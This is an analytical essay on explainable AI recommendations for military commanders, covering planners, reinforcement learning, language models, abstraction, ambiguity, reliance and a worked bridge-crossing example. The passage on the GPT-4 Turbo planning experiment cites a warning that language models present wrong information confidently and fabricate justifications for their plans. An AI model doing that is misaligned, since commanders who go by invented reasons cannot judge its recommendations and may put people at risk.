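# Explainable machine decisions for military commanders under abstraction and ambiguity

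## What a commander decides and what a machine recommends

A military decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. Older systems mostly display maps, units and supplies, while newer ones propose what to do. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a group of AI programs that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the programs turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, do not select or strike targets on their own, and leave commanders in charge of every decision. A trade report, MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, adds that the programs are meant to recommend courses of action, which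 are plans a commander could adopt.

A commander who receives a machine's recommendation has to accept, change or refuse it, often in less time than a staff would need to work out an alternative. Explainable systems are supposed to help by giving reasons for the recommendation. Those reasons are hard to give and hard to check because the machine works from a simplified description of the situation, and the orders and reports behind that description are often ambiguous.

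### From an order to an action

Most commanders start from somebody else's order. In the U.S. Army, the order states a task and the commander's intent, which is the purpose and desired end state that subordinates are to serve when the plan no longer fits. *Mission Command* (2019), the Army's doctrine on command, calls for an intent that fits in a brief paragraph and that soldiers two levels down can remember without the written order. The manual reprints part of a letter that Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army and to damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could get, but left the plan of campaign to him. Sherman replied with his own plan. He also inferred from Grant's purpose that he had to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, a duty that would affect many of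 his later choices.

A commander's purpose is hard for a machine to use because it is stated in a few sentences of ordinary prose. A person or a program has to turn those sentences into a test that some plans pass and others fail.

A commander's staff helps turn an order into a plan. Each section of a headquarters keeps a running estimate, a judgement of its own field that it revises as reports come in. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 commentary, treats this estimate as the basic unit of staff work. When time allows, the US Army then plans in seven steps, which *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022) lists as receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action, wargaming them, comparing them, approving one and writing the order. Wargaming a plan means playing it through in sequence against what the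 enemy could do. The staff discards plans that cannot accomplish the mission within the available time, space and resources, and repairs others. The whole process takes days or weeks. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, reduce planning to four parts: mission analysis, then developing, analysing and choosing a course of action. They stress the importance of forecasting the enemy, because a plan based on a wrong forecast may miss its objective and expose the troops to more danger.

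The commander then chooses a plan. One plan may be faster and another safer, and a comparison table cannot determine how much risk the purpose is worth. Once the operation is under way, the commander usually has to decide only the next action. Nobody can judge that action entirely by itself, though. For example, sending out a scout wastes an hour unless the scout's report could change what the unit does afterwards.

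### Three kinds of machine

A planner searches a model, which is a set of rules for what each action leads to. One common method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible futures. At some points in the tree the program picks an action, and at others, called chance nodes, it draws an outcome it does not control. In each cycle, as *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) describes, the program follows a path to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, plays the situation out from there by a simple rule, and uses the result to update the averages along the path. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) studies one spacecraft chasing another. The pursuer's search covers nine possible thrusts and assumes the opponent either coasts or flees, so it does not account for any other behavior. The spacecraft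 then executes the thrust the search tried most often. Other planners use hand-written military knowledge. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) describes one called CADET, a tool for planning US Army ground operations. CADET took a commander's sketch and short statement of a course of action, worked out the detailed tasks, estimated the enemy's reactions, and displayed the result after about 20 seconds on a laptop.

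Reinforcement learning trains a program through trial and error in simulation. In the terms of *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), an agent (the program) selects an action in the current state of its environment and receives a reward; over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule that maps states to actions so as to collect the most reward in the long run. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) says such an assistant appeals to a headquarters because it can propose more courses of action than a staff has time to consider. Army researchers have trained such agents on TigerClaw, a river-crossing battle inside the computer game StarCraft II. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), the enemy either repeats a fixed script or charges in an all-out attack. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*,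 give the scoring for the same battle: ten points for each unit that advances over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, minus ten for each retreat over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost. Whoever wrote that rule decided that getting one unit across offsets the loss of another. The strongest learned agent in their comparison had practised on 112,000 simulated battles and, like other agents trained this way, outputs an action without giving reasons.

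A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text, including plans and reasons for them. It needs no practice battles for the task at hand. Goecks and Waytowich gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since overtaken by newer ones, excerpts of doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units, and had it assign one command to every friendly unit in TigerClaw. The model returned a plan in seconds. Over 50 simulated battles for each version of the system, the plans it drafted from text alone scored higher on average than the learned policies, and the best version fell 3.4% short of a human expert's mean score. The plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The researchers suspect this happened because the model issued one order per unit at the start and never corrected it, whereas the human expert and the learned agents could adjust throughout.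 The instructions also asked the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, so the same text-producing process generated both the plan and the reasons for it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications.

A fielded system may well combine these methods. Park and colleagues propose joining hand-written rules, learned networks and newer AI techniques in one architecture. A language model can also draft plans for a simulator to score, but the scores are only as reliable as the simulator. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) introduces a test for programs that generate courses of action. It includes a stylised estimate of combat losses and states that this is not a validated combat model.

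### Abstraction and ambiguity

Abstraction means describing a situation by the features that matter for the decision and leaving out the rest. The text that Goecks and Waytowich gave their language model reduced the terrain to a river running from north to south and four bridges, each with a name and exit coordinates. That may be enough for a battle in a computer game. A commander moving a real column would also want to know how much weight each bridge can bear and whether refugees are filling the roadway. Staffs simplify too, and American officers sort what they know under mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops, time, and civil considerations. The hard part for a staff or a machine is picking the features that matter before knowing how things will turn out. A feature left out of the description cannot affect the recommendation, and the plan may look complete without it.

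Ambiguity is a state in which an order, a piece of evidence or a probability can reasonably be read in more than one way. After 2012, for example, the U.S. Army used the term "mission command" for a philosophy of command, a system and a whole function of the force. By 2019 it conceded that this had created unforeseen ambiguity, because different generations of leaders expected different things from the term. Unlike a commander who lacks a fact, such as how many trucks are coming, an officer unsure which meaning his superior intended could not settle the question by counting.

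Abstraction and ambiguity make each other worse. A program that has to classify every vehicle as "civilian" or "hostile" will turn an ambiguous sighting into a label with a percentage, which hides the other possible interpretations. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* attributes AI's successes in chess and Go partly to complete knowledge of the state of play, whereas information in war is incomplete, uncertain and sometimes deceptive. The article also says that humans excel in such conditions, but that claim needs its own evidence.

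### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Reliance is the act of following the system's recommendation. A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions.

People often use trust, trustworthiness and reliance interchangeably, but they are different. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reports that the head of the US Air Combat Command did not trust Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI project, and that Maven's former director admitted its early versions had been right little more than half the time. His distrust was appropriate for Maven as it was then, but it isn't evidence about Maven in 2026. A general short of time might still have relied on it because nothing faster was available. An officer who trusts a good system can also have good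 reasons to overrule it in a particular case.

A commander should aim for calibrated reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A good average record is not enough for this, because the commander has to tell the cases apart. Breaking Defense reported that Brigadier General Ross Coffman, speaking at an Association of the US Army conference on AI, suggested that every piece of information from a machine should come with a "confidence factor". He also used human performance as the standard, and noted that soldiers scanning through a gunsight pick up only 80 to 85% of what is there. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, accepts that AI can increasingly support operational planning and even emulate parts of it, but argues that this should not lead to uncritical reliance.

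### The column at the bridge

In a hypothetical case, a medical column has orders to "secure the bridge and reach the town before dark". There are vehicles near the bridge that belong either to evacuees or to an armed group. The column can cross now, send a drone to look first, or take a longer road to the north. Sending the drone takes an hour and, by assumption, shows whose vehicles they are, after which the column either crosses or turns north.

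| Next action | Hours to the town if the vehicles carry evacuees | Hours to the town if they carry an armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 2 | 12 |
| Send a drone first | 3 | 7 |
| Take the north road | 6 | 6 |

The machine puts the probability of evacuees at 90% and recommends crossing now, which at those odds has the lowest average time.

Counting only hours is a simplification. The figure of 12 represents everything that could go wrong in a meeting with an armed group, including the deaths of medics, and there is no agreed way to express deaths in hours. Hours are also not equally important under the order, because a delay matters little if the column still arrives in daylight but violates the order if it runs past dusk. Using hours does keep the arithmetic simple enough to check by hand.

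The machine has supplied the confidence factor that Coffman asked for, but it settles little. Before agreeing, the commander would want to know which sensor or report produced the 90%, how old that information is, and how often vehicles that scored 90% have turned out to carry evacuees. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data do not exist. Driving time on a known road is close to the first kind, but who is in the vehicles and what they will do when a column approaches belong to the second. An armed group that wanted the bridge would have good reason to look like evacuees.

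The commander would also need to know how the program interpreted the order. If "secure" means holding the bridge, the north road fails the order however quickly it reaches the town, but it may be acceptable if "secure" means only a safe passage. The commander should also ask whether the program compared crossing with the drone, by how much crossing came out ahead, and how far the 90% could fall before another action ranked higher. Any reasons on the screen need checking too, since they may not describe what produced the recommendation. Somebody should be able to say whether the system has ever handled a medical column or only armoured battles in a game, and who is responsible for the crossing if the vehicles turn out to hold armed men.

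The machine's recommendation also leaves out how much daylight remains. With ten hours left, the column can wait for the drone and still arrive before dark whatever the drone finds, but with two and a half, it can meet the order only by crossing immediately and carrying evacuees in the vehicles.

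## Deciding which judgements stay with the commander

The commander at the bridge has no time to redo all of the machine's work, so must rely on it for some parts of the decision. The usual advice is to let machines calculate and leave judgements involving abstraction and ambiguity to people. This advice depends on two claims, that machines handle such judgements badly and that people handle them well. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the second gets less scrutiny.

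### The Fitts list

The advice goes back to a study that the US Air Navigation Development Board funded in 1950 on what people should do in a future air traffic control system. Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts wrote the report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which named six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better.

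| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
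| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Abstraction was one of their reasons. A driver recognises his own car from any angle, in bad light or under a coat of dust, and anyone can grasp what triangles of all shapes have in common. No instrument of 1951 was that versatile. They attributed judgement to long memory, which let an experienced controller handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar cases.

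The psychologists claimed less for the list than many later users did. They called some of their statements little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Even the list's defenders accept that part of it is out of date. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) concede that machine learning had by then given computers a form of inductive reasoning, the drawing of general principles from particular observations, and that statistical prediction was competing with human judgement.

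Other critics rejected the comparison itself. De Winter and Dodou recount that in 1963 Jordan accepted the facts in the list but argued that describing people in the terms used for machines leads engineers to design the person out of the system. A year earlier, Fitts had reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they could in principle program a computer to perform it as well or better. An entry in the human column may therefore only reflect what psychology has yet to explain. Fitts called his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Dekker and Woods added in 2002 that strengths and weaknesses are not fixed, because handing a task to a computer changes what the people around it can do. For example, a staff that stops plotting units by hand may become worse at noticing that a plotted position makes no sense.

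De Winter and Dodou reply that designers still have to decide what to automate, and that critics who recommend teamwork between people and machines don't explicitly say what that should be. They are right that designers have to choose. But giving each task to the person or machine that does it better requires current measurements of how well each does it, which a list from 1951 can't provide.

The 1951 report's warnings about monitoring have held up better. Fitts and colleagues wrote that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the situation just before it. They proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. A commander who only approves a machine's recommendations is doing the kind of monitoring they thought people did badly.

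### What defence ministries have claimed

Later versions of the claim replaced the list with a scale of uncertainty. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) ranked tasks from practised skills, such as holding an aircraft level, through following rules to using knowledge and expertise. She thought computers suited the lower end if their sensors were reliable, and people suited the upper end, where situations are vague and no best answer can be calculated. She judged that expertise lay beyond computers "for now". Her evidence included an image-recognition program that was right 15.8% of the time, a result reported as a breakthrough then but of little use for judging machines in 2026.

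In May 2021, Australia's Department of Defence issued *Challenge Problems*, a call for military research proposals. *Challenge Problems* described forming a strategy against an opponent under fundamental uncertainty as "presently largely beyond the capabilities of machines". It explained that machines assume statistical predictability and settle on solutions that their environment has in effect fixed in advance. It asked for programs that could play games in which the players' actions change the rules, perhaps without their opponents knowing, and in which each side has hidden goals that may also change. A program that has learned only one fixed game cannot rely on what it learned when the game changes.

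The Australian text also described the task as challenging for humans, so it does not support the idea that a commander will do well wherever a machine does badly. It was a request for research and did not report any comparison of human and machine performance. Since 2021, machine scores on abstract puzzles have risen steeply.

In May 2024, British defence planners still divided work between people and machines in the old way. They gave machines the analysis of large amounts of data and thought people were better suited to uncertainty, where they could use creativity, intuition and experience. In support, they quoted a sentence that repeats items of the Fitts list almost word for word, from a 2002 article by Hoffman and colleagues, whom de Winter and Dodou count among the list's critics. The planners also conceded that mental shortcuts can lead people into error in novel or ambiguous situations,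 which are the kind they wanted to leave to people.

### How experienced commanders decide

The best case for the part of the claim about humans comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied people making urgent decisions at work, in settings such as firefighting and intensive care, according to the introduction to McKinsey's interview with him, *Strategic decisions*. According to *Expert Intuition*, an online chapter summary, Klein expected fire commanders to compare options but found that experienced commanders recognised the type of situation and knew what to do without consciously weighing alternatives.

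In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a commander notices a few cues and matches them to a familiar kind of situation. From the match, the commander gets a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that action, and goes ahead if no problem appears. If one does, the commander adjusts the plan, and imagines the next most typical action only if no adjustment helps. If an event contradicts the commander's expectations, the commander reconsiders whether the first match was correct.

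Cummings gives an example that fits the model, the airliner that lost its engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The captain had to choose between the river and a nearby airport, and by her account he used a quick mental simulation to decide on the river. Meanwhile, the aircraft's computers trimmed the plane and calculated the ideal gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to hold.

If Klein is right, a ranked table of three courses of action may be of little use to an experienced officer under pressure, because such an officer doesn't decide by comparing options. A machine could help more by testing the officer's favoured plan, for instance by pointing out that the vehicles at the bridge have not moved for six hours, although evacuees would normally keep going.

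The model describes how experts decide but doesn't show that their decisions are right. Klein's accounts also relied heavily on interviews after the event, and people don't reliably remember how they made past decisions. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) describes human memory as a fast and powerful pattern matcher that partly rebuilds the past from present expectations. It also describes how decision-makers can become fixed on a familiar pattern and explain away whatever does not fit. The more the present resembles an earlier case, the harder it is to abandon the pattern. So the pattern matching that lets a fire commander act in seconds can also produce a confident mistake.

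### When experience deserves belief

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors of intuition, to find out where they disagreed, and they found that they mostly agreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, not on how sure the person feels.

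Maital (2009), summarising the article, says skilled intuition requires an environment of "high validity", in which there are stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. An officer who has spent thirty years in an irregular environment may therefore have strong opinions but no skill.

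Kahneman and Klein named warfare, along with poker, as an environment that can be both highly valid and very uncertain, because good moves reliably improve the odds even though any one may fail. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to dismiss a commander's intuition.

Feedback is the harder condition to meet in war. A poker player plays thousands of hands and learns each result within minutes, but a commander takes part in few battles, and a result may reveal little about the decision behind it. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on spurious correlations. Hindsight further distorts what people learn from results. The National Research Council cites experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people did no better than chance at forecasting how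 various situations would turn out, while a different group, told the outcomes, judged them to have been likely all along.

Within one operation, some judgements meet both conditions and others meet neither. Drivers learn how long a loaded column takes on a bad road because they drive such roads every week and find out each time how long the trip took. The signs of an enemy's intention are much less regular, since the enemy may change its behaviour once others understand it. The vehicles at the bridge are an awkward case because, if the commander takes the north road, nobody in the column will find out who was in them. An officer who has avoided a hundred such groups may feel experienced at recognising armed men but have had almost no feedback. Exercises can supply more, but they teach the officer the habits of whoever plays the enemy.

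Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to machines too. A program that learns from data also needs stable links between what it observes and what follows, and outcomes to learn from. Where a commander's intuition is unreliable because the enemy keeps changing, a model trained on the enemy's past behaviour is likely to be less reliable as well. A machine can pool the experience of hundreds of columns, more than any officer could live through, but an officer may know something missing from the data, such as a rumour at the last checkpoint that an armed group had seized a convoy of civilian vans. Neither advantage holds for every judgement that involves abstraction or ambiguity, so the conditions give no general reason to leave such judgements to people.

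### Prediction and judgement

In 2022, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divided decisions on different grounds. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgement as determining what matters and how much each outcome is worth. Machines are making prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes human judgement more important in war, because someone still has to decide what the predictions are for.

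This division is appealing because it does not require people to be cleverer than machines. At the bridge, the 90% chance of evacuees is a prediction, which a better sensor could make more accurate. The 12 hours entered for a meeting with an armed group are mostly a judgement, because they depend on what a medic's life is worth in hours, and no sensor could measure that.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the strategy scholar James Johnson (2022) uses the same two terms but expects several pressures to blur the line between them in practice. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. He cites research finding that people defer to machines more readily as a task becomes more stressful and demanding. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system which selects what a person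 sees, without disclosing what it left out, has power over that person's thinking. A commander who sees only "civilian, 90%" is making just part of the judgement.

Prediction also involves judgements from the start. Whoever chose the categories "civilian" and "hostile" also decided that the machine would never report a family travelling with an armed escort. The Australian research call describes a related problem in choosing defence projects, where reducing many people's value judgements to one simple measure causes trouble.

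The division is still useful despite these objections if people use it to inspect a recommendation and don't assume that the software already follows it. An officer can ask whether more evidence would change a number on the screen or whether the number reflects somebody's preference. For some numbers, both will be true. People can also make a judgement in advance and build it into the software. Johnson accepts that automation generally helps where information is good and the judgement is precise and predictable. Choosing the quickest of several equally safe roads fits that description. Choosing how much danger to accept for speed usually doesn't, because the answer depends on the patients on board and what the superior wanted.

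### Johnson on orientation

Johnson's main argument starts from the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Soldiers often cite the loop as a reason to go faster, but Johnson thinks they neglect orientation, the step in which people give meaning to what they observe. Boyd held that genetic heritage, cultural traditions, past experience and present circumstances shape a person's orientation, which in turn shapes what the person notices, decides and does.

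Johnson argues that machines can't supply this. They draw patterns from past data, but war produces few comparable cases, and enemies try to break whatever rules exist. Small events can also have disproportionately large effects. People cope by reasoning to the best explanation of what they see (abduction) and by reflecting on their own thinking. He concludes that more automation will make people more important in command, and that limiting AI to low-level tasks won't contain its effects, because a minor tactical act can have strategic consequences.

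Part of this depends on what machines could do in 2022. Johnson had in mind programs trained on fixed sets of data for narrow tasks, such as playing StarCraft II. A current language model can suggest several explanations for the same parked vehicles and describe what we would expect to see if each were true. We need to test whether those explanations are any good, and we can't settle that in advance by appealing to "orientation". Johnson also admits that human intuition often produces biases and blind spots. A commander's orientation can be a poor one, because the past experience that helps them make sense of a scene can also lead them to misread it.

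Another part of his argument does not depend on machines being weak. He asks which interests a state should sacrifice its soldiers for, and when restraint is worth more than coercion. A program could write a persuasive answer to either question, but no later event would show the answer to be correct, as one can for a predicted arrival time, and the program would bear none of the consequences.

### Thinking spread over people and tools

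Pfaff doubts the assumption, shared by every division so far, that one can say where the machine's thinking ends and the commander's begins. He draws on Edwin Hutchins, whose *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats thinking as spread over people, tools and surroundings. Even a paper map takes over some of the work, because it records where the units are and leaves officers free to argue about what to do. An AI system takes over more by sorting reports, detecting anomalies and proposing explanations, so officers do less to assemble the picture and more to interpret it.

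Pfaff argues from this that reliability is the wrong standard for a machine that proposes plans. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call a question with a right answer a puzzle and one without an objectively correct solution a mystery. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, so people can check the answer and retrain the machine. Pfaff considers predicting the enemy's intentions a mystery. For mysteries, he would judge the people and machines together by their fit, meaning whether they pick up what matters, produce sensible explanations and correct themselves over repeated cycles of decision.

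He also explains why a neat division of work between commander and machine may fail even when the machine works well. Following John Zerilli and colleagues, he notes that people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail and lose skills they no longer use, so a machine may be most dangerous when it is most reliable. An officer told to keep "the judgement" while the machine does everything leading up to it may lose much of the attention and skill that judgement requires.

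This is a serious objection to dividing work by kind of mind, but the work still has to be divided. Pfaff wants commanders to decide which functions they delegate and which judgements they retain. His measure of success, that a predator need only catch enough prey to survive, also suits some decisions better than others. A headquarters that makes the same sort of decision daily can tolerate some failures as it learns. But a medical column may cross this bridge only once, and good average performance over later cycles wouldn't help the people in it.

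### A rule for the bridge

A workable rule is for the commander to ask, for each judgement the decision depends on, what could show it to be wrong and how soon. This doesn't require knowing whether people or machines are better at ambiguity.

If outcomes come back often and quickly, the commander should rely on whichever has the better record on that task, the machine or the people. If there is no such record, the machine's percentage and the officer's hunch are both untested, and the commander should look for another observation or an action that is acceptable whether or not they are right. If no outcome could settle the matter, because it concerns what the order means or how much danger the purpose justifies, the commander decides. The commander has the authority to do so, having received the order, being able to ask the superior about it and having to answer for the risk. The commander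 should settle such matters before looking at the recommendation, because forming an independent view afterwards is hard.

At the bridge, the machine should estimate travel times, provided it has timed loaded vehicles on these roads. Judging who is in the parked vehicles is harder. If other columns have met similar groups in the same district and reported who they were, the machine may have a record that deserves weight. Otherwise, the 90% estimate is one report among several, as is the commander's impression that the people look like families. In that case, the drone is a good option if daylight allows, because it would replace both guesses with an observation. Taking the north road avoids the need to guess, but it is acceptable only if "secure the bridge" does not mean holding it.

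The commander should therefore decide what "secure" means, by radioing the superior if there is time and otherwise by working from the purpose of the mission. The commander should also weigh the danger to the medics against the delay to the patients waiting in the town. The machine can show how its ranking changes with different answers, but it should not assume an answer without telling anyone. The machine and the staff both need to contribute to the list of actions. The machine may propose a road the staff had not considered, and a sergeant may know someone in the town who could say by phone who the vehicles belong to.

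Before the column moves, the commander should also name what would make it stop, such as visible weapons or a vehicle pulling across the road. The machine can watch for those signs, since people do this poorly over long periods, but the lead driver should be free to brake without waiting for the machine.

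## Checking the machine's picture of the situation

Travel times in the bridge decision may be less safe to leave to a machine than they seem, because even a good estimate assumes that the column can get across. If the machine's description leaves out the bridge's weight limit, the estimate may be for a journey that trucks can't make.

Choosing the description is hard because the details that matter depend on the action. Paint never matters for driving a truck, but width matters for wide vehicles and strength for heavy ones. Keeping every detail is impractical because each yes-or-no fact about a scene doubles the number of possible situations. Ten facts allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. A planner can handle such a scene only if most of the facts are discarded first.

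### Merging situations

A state abstraction is a map from detailed situations to coarser ones. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, call the detailed situations ground states, the coarser ones abstract states, and the map φ. The planner works out one best action for each abstract state, and the column takes that action in every ground state under it. If φ sends both "standing bridge, bears 40 tonnes" and "standing bridge, bears 5 tonnes" to "passable", the planner recommends the same action for both.

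Merging situations under one label is harmless if the same action is best in all of them. A green bridge and a grey one can share a label, and so can a dry approach road and a muddy one, as long as crossing is the best choice in both cases. When the best actions differ, any single recommendation is wrong for some of the situations under the label.

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that had just left Bandar Abbas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the fragility of military AI, Jatho and Kroll (2022) trace part of the error to a tracking number. The ship's Aegis combat system had given the number to the airliner and later reused it for a fighter far away. When someone asked about the airliner by its old number, the operator described the aircraft that now had that number, a descending fighter. That answer, together with the airliner's course towards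 the ship, led to the decision to fire.

### A bridge marked "passable"

Suppose the machine's map marks every standing bridge "passable", but 20% of standing bridges cannot bear trucks. Suppose also that a weak bridge would be as bad for the column as an armed group, and that the drone can show whether the bridge is strong enough. The calculation leaves out the parked vehicles.

| Next action | Hours if the bridge is strong (80%) | Hours if the bridge is weak (20%) | Average hours |
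|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 2 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Send a drone first | 3 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Take the north road | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A machine that assumes "passable" means strong plans with only the strong-bridge column, where crossing takes two hours and the drone option takes three, so it recommends crossing. When the average includes weak bridges, the drone option is faster by 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and the recommendation reverses. If p is the share of weak bridges, crossing averages 2 + 10p hours and the drone option averages 3 + 4p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so the drone option is faster on average when more than one bridge in six is weak.

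The label causes a longer delay than those 12 minutes. If the map separated strong bridges from weak ones, the column could cross the strong ones and go around the weak ones, taking an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 hours. Even a machine that accounts for the 20% chance of a weak bridge, and sensibly sends the drone, loses an hour on average because the label merges the two kinds. More careful arithmetic with the same label cannot recover that hour, but a better label could. If an engineer's survey already lists the bridge's load limit, somebody only has to look it up.

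A confidence figure would not reveal the problem either. The machine could be 99% sure that the bridge is standing, and be right, even if the bridge cannot hold the trucks sent across it.

### How large the loss can be

Abel and colleagues prove a limit on what a planner can lose by merging situations. They assume that the program earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The planner may merge two situations only if the value of every available action is nearly the same in both. Under that condition, for every situation s:

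V\*(s) − Vφ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A detailed situation, such as the column waiting at this particular bridge |
| V\*(s) | The total reward to expect from s onwards under the best possible plan |
| Vφ(s) | The total reward to expect from s onwards under the plan that is best for the merged situations |
| ε (epsilon) | The largest difference allowed between two merged situations in the value of any action |
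| γ (gamma) | The discount factor, from 0 to just under 1, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now |

The left-hand side is the loss from planning on the coarse picture, which is zero when ε is zero. The bound is uninformative once the right-hand side reaches 1/(1 − γ), because no plan can earn more than that. With γ at 0.9, a plan can earn at most 10 and the bound is 200ε, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05. With γ at 0.99, that happens at 0.005. The further ahead a planner looks, the more alike the merged situations have to be, because a small error can recur at every later step.

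If we treat the bridge choice as a single decision, γ is 0. If we also rescale the hours so that 2 hours gives a reward of 1 and 12 hours gives 0, crossing is worth 1 on a strong bridge and 0 on a weak one. Then ε is 1 and the bound is 2, twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the label "passable". It would give one for a label that grouped 40-tonne and 60-tonne bridges, because crossing has the same result for the column's trucks on both.

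Measuring ε exactly requires the true value of every action, and finding those values means solving the detailed problem that the abstraction was supposed to avoid. Designers can instead merge situations that have similar immediate rewards and lead to similar next situations, which is easier to check. Abel and colleagues prove a bound for that case too, but it grows with the number of detailed situations and soon becomes useless for a large problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the tolerance as something designers can tune, where a looser tolerance gives a smaller description but a weaker guarantee.

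A headquarters has no detailed model of the war to compare with the machine's picture, so it cannot use the theorem as a guarantee. It can still apply the theorem's condition by asking, for each label on the screen, how much any action's outcome could vary among the things the label covers.

### Written and learned descriptions

Designers write some abstractions by hand. Anyone who reads the terrain description that Goecks and Waytowich gave their language model can see that it contains no load limits, and can object. But a written list contains only what its designers thought of.

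Other abstractions come from data. A neural network trained on pictures of bridges learns whichever features help it tell strong bridges from weak ones. Some may be useful details that no designer would have listed, such as a slight sag in the deck. Others may be shortcut features, which accompany the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. If most pictures of strong bridges were taken in a dry summer and most of weak ones in a wet spring, the network could score well by using the height of the river. Testing it on other pictures from the same archive would not expose this, because river height would be linked to bridge strength in those pictures too.

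Jatho and Kroll wrote their essay partly in reply to General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command. Murray had given the example of a tank gunner who must identify 90% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, and said he could not imagine an algorithm failing to do better. Jatho and Kroll answer that flash cards test a much narrower skill than recognising a target. A program trained on one kind of image distortion, such as electrical noise, can match or beat people on that kind, but the improvement does not carry over to rain on the lens or missing parts of the picture. They also point to research in which programs did worse on new images collected in the same way as the old ones, while people did not.

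These results concern image classifiers from before 2022, and their numbers would not transfer to current models. Jatho and Kroll's warning about unfamiliar situations is more general. When no pattern the system has learned applies, they write, it "will give guidance nonetheless". At the bridge, the commander might see the same neat recommendation whether the machine had learned from a thousand such crossings or none. Jatho and Kroll doubt that more sensors would solve this. More sensors give an enemy more to fake but also more possible ways to deceive the system, and they consider it an open question which effect is larger.

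### From ARC to ARC-AGI-3

The best-known tests of machine abstraction started with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, number and position, so specialist knowledge gives no advantage.

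For several years machines did badly. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced an easier set of puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Mitchell tested GPT-4 on that set in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), and it still scored far below humans. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of a private ARC set, and the best entry reached about 54%. Shortly afterwards a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, run at its high-effort setting, scored 88% on a different set of 100 puzzles.

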